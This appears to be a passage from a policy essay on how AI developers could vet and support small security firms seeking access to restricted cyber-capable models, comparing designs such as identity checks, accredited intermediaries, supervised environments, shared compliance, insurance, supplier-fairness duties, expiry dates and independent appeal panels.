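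Identity verification could be a small burden for ordinary users. Identity services charge a one-time fee of less than $2 per person. Wybitul estimates that even a badly designed system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's Claude. For comparison, one of Anthropic's existing filters wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

That average is a poor guide to a security firm, since nearly all its queries might fall into a restricted category. Restricting answers mainly helps the many businesses that want a new model for ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI already do a rough version of this with Fable 5 and Daybreak. If Anthropic had had suitable filters ready in April, most of its customers might not have had to wait nine weeks for Fable. Security firms would still have needed a fair way to get verified.

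Honest users gain access if verification unlocks answers that the model previously refused to everyone. If it covers answers that anyone could previously get, they face a new obstacle, and the developer has to show that the extra safety justifies the obstacle. In both cases, verification links real names to sensitive questions, and someone could leak those records or use them for surveillance. Some countries also lack the certificates that a system might require. Wybitul suggests that developers approve researchers there by hand until an equivalent is available.

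### Sharing the work of vetting

A developer that cannot review 100,000 applicants could accredit 100 organisations to review 1,000 each. Anthropic already accepts applications for its two lower tiers through some outside coding tools. But an intermediary can exclude small customers for its own reasons. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, a customer learned that only enterprise teams could apply this way. Developers could require intermediaries to serve individuals too, and users would probably pay a fee. The main danger is that one careless intermediary could admit hundreds of criminals, so the developer would have to audit the intermediaries.

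A supervised computing environment reduces the cost of security for small firms. A security tester logs in to a machine that someone else controls, uses the model there and cannot take attack code away. In Britain, approved researchers already analyse confidential government statistics inside secure systems, and staff check the results before releasing them. Security testing is harder to confine because the tester has to reach the client's network. Synack, a company that organises freelance testers, deals with this by sending their traffic through its own gateway. Some clients would still refuse because the supervisor may see their secrets. Either the model's developer or the government would have to pay for the environment, since charging small firms the full price would recreate the cost barrier.

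A university or professional association could also sponsor applicants who have no record of their own. To avoid the shortage of sponsors that FedRAMP had, a developer could pay sponsors for each review and let people without a sponsor apply another way. The developer should not accept a sponsor that competes with the applicant.

Small organisations that only want safer software may not need the model if they can buy scans like Anthropic's. A developer could go further by running simulated attacks for a clinic and checking that the repairs work. The developer might have to subsidise this for the organisations with the weakest defences, because they can least afford it.

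This is probably the safest way to help small users, but it could take clients from small security firms. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by selling the same findings wholesale to any qualified firm that advises clinics. Its rules have moved in this direction. In October it was not yet reviewing applications for products built on its models, but by December it was reviewing some.

### Help with costs and liability

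Usage credits help firms that have passed the vetting but cannot afford the model. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to cyber defence when it started its trusted access programme. Split among 10,000 small firms, that would be $1,000 each, which is useful for experiments but much less than the $60,000 preparation cost in the earlier example. Credits also encourage a firm to build its product around the donor's model. Vouchers that worked with any supplier would avoid this, but developers would have less reason to fund them.

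Sharing compliance work leaves each firm with less preparation to pay for. Suppose the $60,000 consists of $35,000 for security controls, $15,000 for legal review and $10,000 for staff time. Twenty firms could share a service that manages their devices, logins and activity records for $200,000, or $10,000 each. They could also split a $20,000 legal review of the standard contract, at $1,000 each. With staff time still included, each firm's bill would fall to $21,000. But a thief who broke into the shared service might reach all 20 firms.

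Insurance could make the unlimited liability in OpenAI's August contract easier to bear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance also reduces harm. A company that cannot pay for the damage it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Insurance gives victims someone to claim from, but it may also make the company less careful (moral hazard). It reduces harm overall only if the insurer does enough to counter this, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour and making it pay the first part of any loss. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking instead of safety.

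Suppose a five-person firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $7,500 to cover it. If OpenAI also capped the firm's liability at $5 million, one stolen login would no longer bankrupt the firm. Losses above the cap would fall on OpenAI or the victims. If the firm had a cap but no insurance, it would have less reason to be careful, and no insurer would have a reason to check its precautions.

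Trout proposes requiring AI developers, rather than their customers, to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that they own together. He works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. A mutual for security firms could disadvantage new competitors, because its established members would decide whether to cover them.

### Relief for small firms in finance and medicine

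In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial firms, where they could try new products on a limited number of customers. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors found that firms that entered then raised 15% more capital than firms that did not, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%.

The regulator chose which firms to admit, so investors might have preferred them anyway. But the result held when the researchers compared early entrants with firms admitted later. They attribute it partly to investors learning more about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs and uncertainty. A supervised trial could similarly help a new security firm persuade clients to hire it. However, places in the sandbox were limited. The regulator accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants, and firms without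 a place may fall further behind if having one helps their competitors raise money.

Fee waivers help less when the fee is a small part of the total cost. In the United States, a company with fewer than 500 employees can get a waiver of the fee on its first drug application, which was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. A medical device maker with sales of up to $100 million paid about $135,000 for review of a high-risk device, instead of $541,000, and its first such review was free if its sales were no more than $30 million. But in a 2010 survey by Josh Makower, Aabed Meer and Lyn Denend, companies put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to approval at $94 million. Even a complete waiver would cover less than 1% of that. The survey had industry funding and may overstate the cost, but the fee would still be a small part of it if the true figure were half as large.

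These numbers measure how much relief small companies get, but not how many of them entered the market because of it. AI access has no application fee to waive, so relief has to reduce the cost of preparing and waiting.

### Besanson's rules for suppliers

This help does not stop a developer from favouring its own products. Besanson would impose special duties on an AI supplier when other companies depend on its models, would find it hard to leave, and compete with it in several kinds of product. The duties would apply only if the supplier also gives those companies measurably worse service than it gives itself, or withholds a much better model from them without adequate transparency. He measures this withholding by multiplying the tier gap (τ) by exclusivity (κ), and sets the limit at 0.2. By his figures, Mythos Preview scored at least 0.24 in April.

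A supplier that met these conditions would have four duties:

- **Equal service.** It would publish response times, error rates and usage limits, and auditors would check its service with matched requests.
- **Records of recommendations.** If its assistant chose between its own tools and other companies', it would have to record the options and any commercial ties. It could not systematically pick its own tools when others were objectively better.
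- **Fair terms.** It would offer similar customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not punish those who also used other suppliers.
- **Open rules for restricted models.** It would publish its reason for a restriction in advance, accept an audit of whom it admits, and state the technical conditions for wider release, with periodic reviews.

Besanson would tolerate a small gap in service, perhaps 0.10 to 0.15 on his scale from 0 to 1, because audits are imprecise and a supplier that gained nothing from owning its own products might invest less. He prefers these duties to breaking up companies, which would eliminate the savings from making models and products together. He also expects antitrust cases to take 5 to 10 years, too long for a start-up with only enough money for a year.

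The supplier would bear most of the cost of monitoring. In Besanson's illustrative calculation, the overall effect of restricting cyber models ranges from a gain of $5 billion a year to a loss of $5 billion, with a central value of zero. The calculation therefore gives no reason to forbid them, and his rules would allow a genuine safety restriction that met the duties for restricted models.

### How a company could abuse a safety exception

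The duties for restricted models address openness and fairness more directly than safety. A company could meet these duties by publishing a plausible reason, giving some competitors access and promising to review the restriction, even if the restriction prevented hardly any attacks. To judge the safety benefit, an auditor would also need evidence of what attackers could already do with other models.

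The audit of admissions could be too easy to pass. Besanson says every organisation with a comparable legitimate need should get access, but he judged that Glasswing met his conditions in April partly because it included Google and Microsoft. A company could admit two large competitors, cite them as proof of fairness, and still exclude every small one.

The score he caps at 0.2 also gives all excluded customers equal weight. Suppose the tier gap is 0.3 and a developer admits 40% of its customers. The score is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, which is below the limit even if every customer that competes with the developer is excluded. A rule meant to prevent foreclosure should count those competitors separately.

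Auditors could look for this bias by comparing approval rates for two groups of security firms with the same controls and experience, one that competes with the developer and one that does not. If the developer approved 40% of 200 competitors and 60% of 200 other firms, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would then have to justify the gap with evidence about risk. A regulator should choose the auditor, even if the developer pays, because an auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be lenient.

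Equal terms can help newcomers a lot under the right conditions. In 1956, an antitrust settlement forced the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents to other companies free of charge. According to CSET, follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and small and medium-sized companies produced a significant share of the new patents. Martin Watzinger and colleagues, who studied the settlement, found no such rise within telecommunications, where AT&T could still keep competitors out. Security start-ups are in a similar position, so access to a model may not help them much if its developer can disadvantage them in other ways. AI models are also harder to share than patents, because each user takes up computing capacity and may be dangerous.

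### Expiry dates and independent decisions

A restriction can stay in place after the reason for it is gone if nobody has to renew it. OpenAI says it is working to give Daybreak Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but its guide gives no date. A developer could instead announce that it will end each restriction after six months unless it publishes evidence for an extension. To extend one, it would have to consider how well its safeguards work and whether attackers can already download a comparable model.

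Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long used a similar default. It generally publishes a flaw after 90 days even if the vendor has not fixed it. Google reported that vendors' average time to fix flaws found by the team fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. The deadline probably helped, though other improvements may have contributed. Releasing a dangerous model is much harder to undo than publishing one flaw, so extensions have to remain possible. Someone other than the developer should approve them, so that the developer cannot renew every restriction indefinitely.

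The government is one candidate for deciding who gets access. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the June executive order lets developers and officials choose trusted partners together. A developer can also ask officials whether its model crosses a classified threshold for cyber capability. This adds a second opinion, but a small firm cannot see the threshold or the list of partners, and officials may make choices for political reasons.

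Britain's system for official data is more independent. A Research Accreditation Panel approves the people, projects and secure environments involved, so the department that holds the data does not decide alone. A panel for AI access would need security experts, who often work for developers or their large customers, so it would have to exclude members from cases involving their employers.

Having an independent panel decide every application would be expensive and could create a long queue. If there were 10,000 applications and each took 16 hours, the panel would need about 90 reviewers, who would cost $18 million a year at $200,000 each. If it heard only appeals and disputes with competitors, and those made up 5% of applications, it would need about five reviewers, who would cost $1 million a year. Developers could fund the panel through a fixed levy that does not depend on its rulings.

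### The designs compared

| Design | Barrier it reduces | Who pays | Added risk | Closest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criteria and deadlines | Guesswork and open-ended waits | Developer | Fraudsters learn what to fake | Anthropic's Red Team Access |
| Outside appeals | Refusals by a competitor | Mostly the developer | A panel overrules a sound judgement | EU rules for online platforms |
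| Personal approval | Need for an established employer | Applicant and developer | Less supervision | US Defense Department, 2016 |
| Restricted answers | Waiting for a whole model | Developer | Missed dangers and loss of privacy | Fable 5 and Daybreak |
| Accredited intermediaries | Too few reviewers | Users | One careless intermediary admits many | Coding tools that support Anthropic's programme |
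| Supervised environments | Cost of security controls | Developer or government | The supervisor sees client secrets | British official statistics |
| Sponsorship | Lack of a record | Developer | Contacts matter more than skill | FedRAMP's original process |
| Findings and fixes | Need for vetting and expertise | Customer, perhaps with a subsidy | Small security firms lose clients | Anthropic's Mythos scans |
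| Credits and shared compliance | Price and fixed costs | Developer and member firms | Dependence on one supplier, or a shared breach | OpenAI's credits |
| Insurance with a liability cap | Ruinous claims | Insured firm; the developer or victims above the cap | Less care | None for AI access |
| Equal terms for competitors | Foreclosure | Developer | Harder to refuse a risky competitor | AT&T's patents |
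| Expiry dates | Restrictions that outlast their reason | Developer | Release before safeguards are ready | Project Zero's deadline |
| Independent panel | Developer's discretion | Levy on developers | Delay and industry influence | British official data |

### A combined scheme for a five-person firm

Suppose several of these rules had been in force when the eight-month-old testing firm applied. Each founder passes an identity check and supplies evidence of past work, which former clients confirm. The firm gets Defense Access after two days. Within two weeks, it can run simulated attacks from a supervised environment on systems whose owners have confirmed their permission. Anthropic reviews the firm's client service at the same time, so the founders can start earning. After three months without a problem, the firm moves to ordinary Red Team Access.

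If Anthropic turns the firm down, it names the requirement the firm failed. An independent panel then has 20 working days to decide whether a similar applicant that did not compete with Anthropic would have passed.

With shared compliance, the firm would spend roughly $43,000 in total, made up of $21,000 for the shared compliance itself, $7,500 for insurance, and about $14,000 for two weeks of living expenses. On the earlier assumptions, preparing alone and waiting for its first anniversary would cost about $200,000. Even if shared compliance cost twice as much as expected, the firm would save well over $100,000.

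The scheme still has to balance speed against thoroughness. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are criminals. A two-day review catches eight of them, and a 15-day review catches nine. The longer review stops one more criminal but makes 990 honest applicants wait another 13 days each, or about 35 years in total. That could be worthwhile if the criminal would have used the model to attack a hospital. Supervised access eases this tradeoff because a firm can begin work while reviewers continue checking. However, a criminal could still learn something useful under supervision.

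Supervision conflicts with confidentiality. A bank may not want its code on a machine that Anthropic or another outsider monitors, so it may hire the founders' old employer instead. Letting the new firm work unsupervised sooner would help it win the bank's business but would give Anthropic less time to learn whether the firm is trustworthy.

The scheme also works best for people who already have a track record. A talented 19-year-old who has no clients and hasn't been credited with finding any flaws could start with Defense Access and look for flaws in free software, but it might take months to find one. Anthropic could shorten that wait with a practical exam, but a criminal with the same skill would pass it too.
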